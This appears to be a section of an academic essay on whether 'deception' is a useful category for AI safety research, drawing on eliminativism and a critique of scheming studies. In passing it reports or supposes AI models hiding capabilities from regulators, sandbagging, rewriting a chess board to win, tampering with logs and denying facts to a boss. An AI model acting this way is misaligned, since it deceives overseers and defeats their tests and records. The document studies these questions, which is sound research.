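People who say that a category should go can mean different things. Researchers split a category when they replace it with narrower ones, each with its own generalisations, as memory researchers did. Kim proposes this kind of split with his local reductions. People can also keep a word for everyday use while scientists stop generalising about what it covers. Gardeners still need the word "weed", for example, although botanists have no theory of weeds. People abolish a category when they deny that anything belongs to it, as they eventually did with witches and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

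Machery proposes splitting the category of concepts into narrower kinds, such as prototypes, and dropping the general term "concept" from psychology. He accepts that prototypes exist, and his argument doesn't apply to philosophers' use of "concept" because he thinks they mean something else by it. Churchland wants to abolish the category of belief altogether.

The four-line argument against deception supports at most the first two options. Its conclusion could be true even if models do deceive people, just as jade exists although it is two minerals. Abolition also needs the premise that the word "deception" implies something no model has. Ramsey and colleagues explain why that premise is hard to establish. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers had been badly wrong about the planets, but not that the planets didn't exist. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston didn't exist, rather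 than that it was oxygen under another name. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart, and say the conclusion is bound to be a judgement call.

Researchers who split deception into narrower categories also have to decide how to divide it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that an interpretability tool might flag as the same "deceptive" mechanism, since all of them conceal something the model knows. One hides the ability to write malware whenever a regulator is testing the model. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A developer should remove the first and would probably keep the other two, but dividing cases by mechanism might miss this difference. The last two circuits may not be deceptive at all, because withholding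 information need not be an attempt to cause a false belief. So a developer may need one set of categories for building detectors and another for deciding how to respond to what they flag.

### Whether the eliminativist has something better

One reply to eliminativists is that everyday psychology never included claims about the inside of the head. If beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, as Dennett thought, they can exist without any matching parts in the brain or network. Bogdan (2015) argues that commonsense psychology isn't committed to any definite architecture of the mind, and describes it as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that a failure to vindicate common sense doesn't refute it, just as the absence of tables and chairs from quantum physics is no reason to think there are none.

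This reply works well against Ramsey, Stich and Garon, whose argument depends on beliefs being separate internal causes. It works less well for safety researchers who want a detector, because they are making a claim about a model's internals. If deception is only a pattern in behaviour, an eliminativist can agree that the pattern exists and deny that there is any internal state for a probe to detect.

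Defenders can also argue that a category is justified by the predictions it supports, and that eliminativists must offer a replacement that predicts at least as well. The eliminativists set this standard themselves. Ramsey and colleagues say that a central step in eliminativist arguments is typically to show that a better theory should replace the old one. Churchland offered only imagined examples of such a theory. In one, a future neuroscience describes mental states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, and spoken sentences are only their shadows. Interpretability researchers already describe models by points and directions in spaces of thousands of dimensions, but they have no laws in those terms for predicting when a new model will mislead someone.

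Eliminativists have two answers. The lack of a replacement doesn't make the old category any better, since it might predict badly without a rival. And a category that covers different mechanisms does active harm, because people who learn something about one member expect it of the others. Suppose auditors have studied 100 models that mislead users, 80 by trained reflex and 20 by planning. Of these, 5% of the reflex models and 60% of the planners also tamper with their logs:

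(80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.60) / 100 = 16%

The word "deceptive" does not distinguish models that have a reflex from models that plan, which is the difference that matters most. An auditor who knows only that a new model is deceptive will put the chance of tampering at 16%, which is about three times too high if the model has a reflex and nearly four times too low if it plans.

This is a strong argument for splitting the general category, but not for dropping it. If the auditor cannot tell which type the new model is, and expects the same mix as before, 16% is the best estimate available. Splitting also makes estimates less precise when the types do not differ. If the true rate were 16% in both groups, an estimate from the 20 planners alone would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with under 4 for all 100 models. Researchers should split where the types behave very differently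 and can be told apart, and they can find out whether this is so only by comparing the types under a common heading.

### A lesson from ape language

Some critics of deception research have raised similar worries without wanting to drop the category. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such anecdotes but didn't work out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that one "sentence"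 of 16 signs was a repeated demand for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theoretical foundations, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one study of sandbagging, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and they did, which fits the simpler explanation that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of hacking included unexpected moves that might be meant to confuse the opponent, but an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the chess study's claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

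They also suggest changing the cover story used in the test. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down sounds sinister. If it wavers just as much between recommending dessert A, as instructed, and dessert B, which it has learned is better, the wavering may have nothing to do with avoiding shutdown.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers back up anecdotes with counts and statistics, include suitable controls, define the theory under test, and avoid "unduly mentalistic language". They still accept words like "deception", which they say are often hard to avoid and may be part of a reasonable description of what a model does. On their account, an agent deceives if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. Where researchers cannot establish both conditions, they advise using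 mentalistic terms with "due caution". An eliminativist would object to the word "deception" even when the evidence was good, whereas Summerfield and colleagues say what evidence would justify it. Their account is too narrow, because people can also deceive by leaving something out.

They want better methods because they take seriously the possibility that AI systems scheme. They reject the objection that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, arguing that letting the stakes affect how one reads the evidence encourages groupthink and damages the field's credibility. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect judgments about whether a model schemes, but a developer can still reasonably take precautions before that question is settled. Some later research comes closer to their standards. For example, Dreadnode's audit of cheating covered every run and compared several prompts.

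### What to look for and what to report

These positions would have interpretability researchers do different things with the trading agent:

| Position | What to search for | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the category | Regularities in the activations, stated without beliefs or aims | Which changes to the activations make a denial more or less likely |
| Split it | A mechanism for each narrower behaviour, such as denying a tip or leaving it out | Which behaviours each mechanism produces, with no claim about deception in general |
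| Keep it as a role | A state that tracks what the boss knows and helps to choose the reply | Whether the state fills the role in this model, as one realizer among possible others |
| Keep it as a pattern | The causes of the pattern, and especially of its exceptions | How much the internal finding improves on predictions from the agent's apparent aims |
| Use the term with caution | Evidence that the agent represents the truth while stating a falsehood | How often this happens, compared with suitable controls |

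Suppose that suppressing one internal state cuts the agent's denials from 80 in 100 conversations to 10, but the agent still leaves the tip out of 60 in 100 written reports, the same rate as before. An abolitionist would publish those figures and what the researchers changed. Someone who wanted to split the category would announce a mechanism for denials and look for another behind the omissions. Someone who thinks of deception as a role would check whether the state changes when the boss already knows about the tip, and would call the state at most one of the agent's ways of deceiving. A defender of real patterns would ask whether the state explains the ten remaining denials. Summerfield and colleagues would want the experiment repeated with a harmless secret, such as a surprise party, before anyone described the state as part of a scheme.
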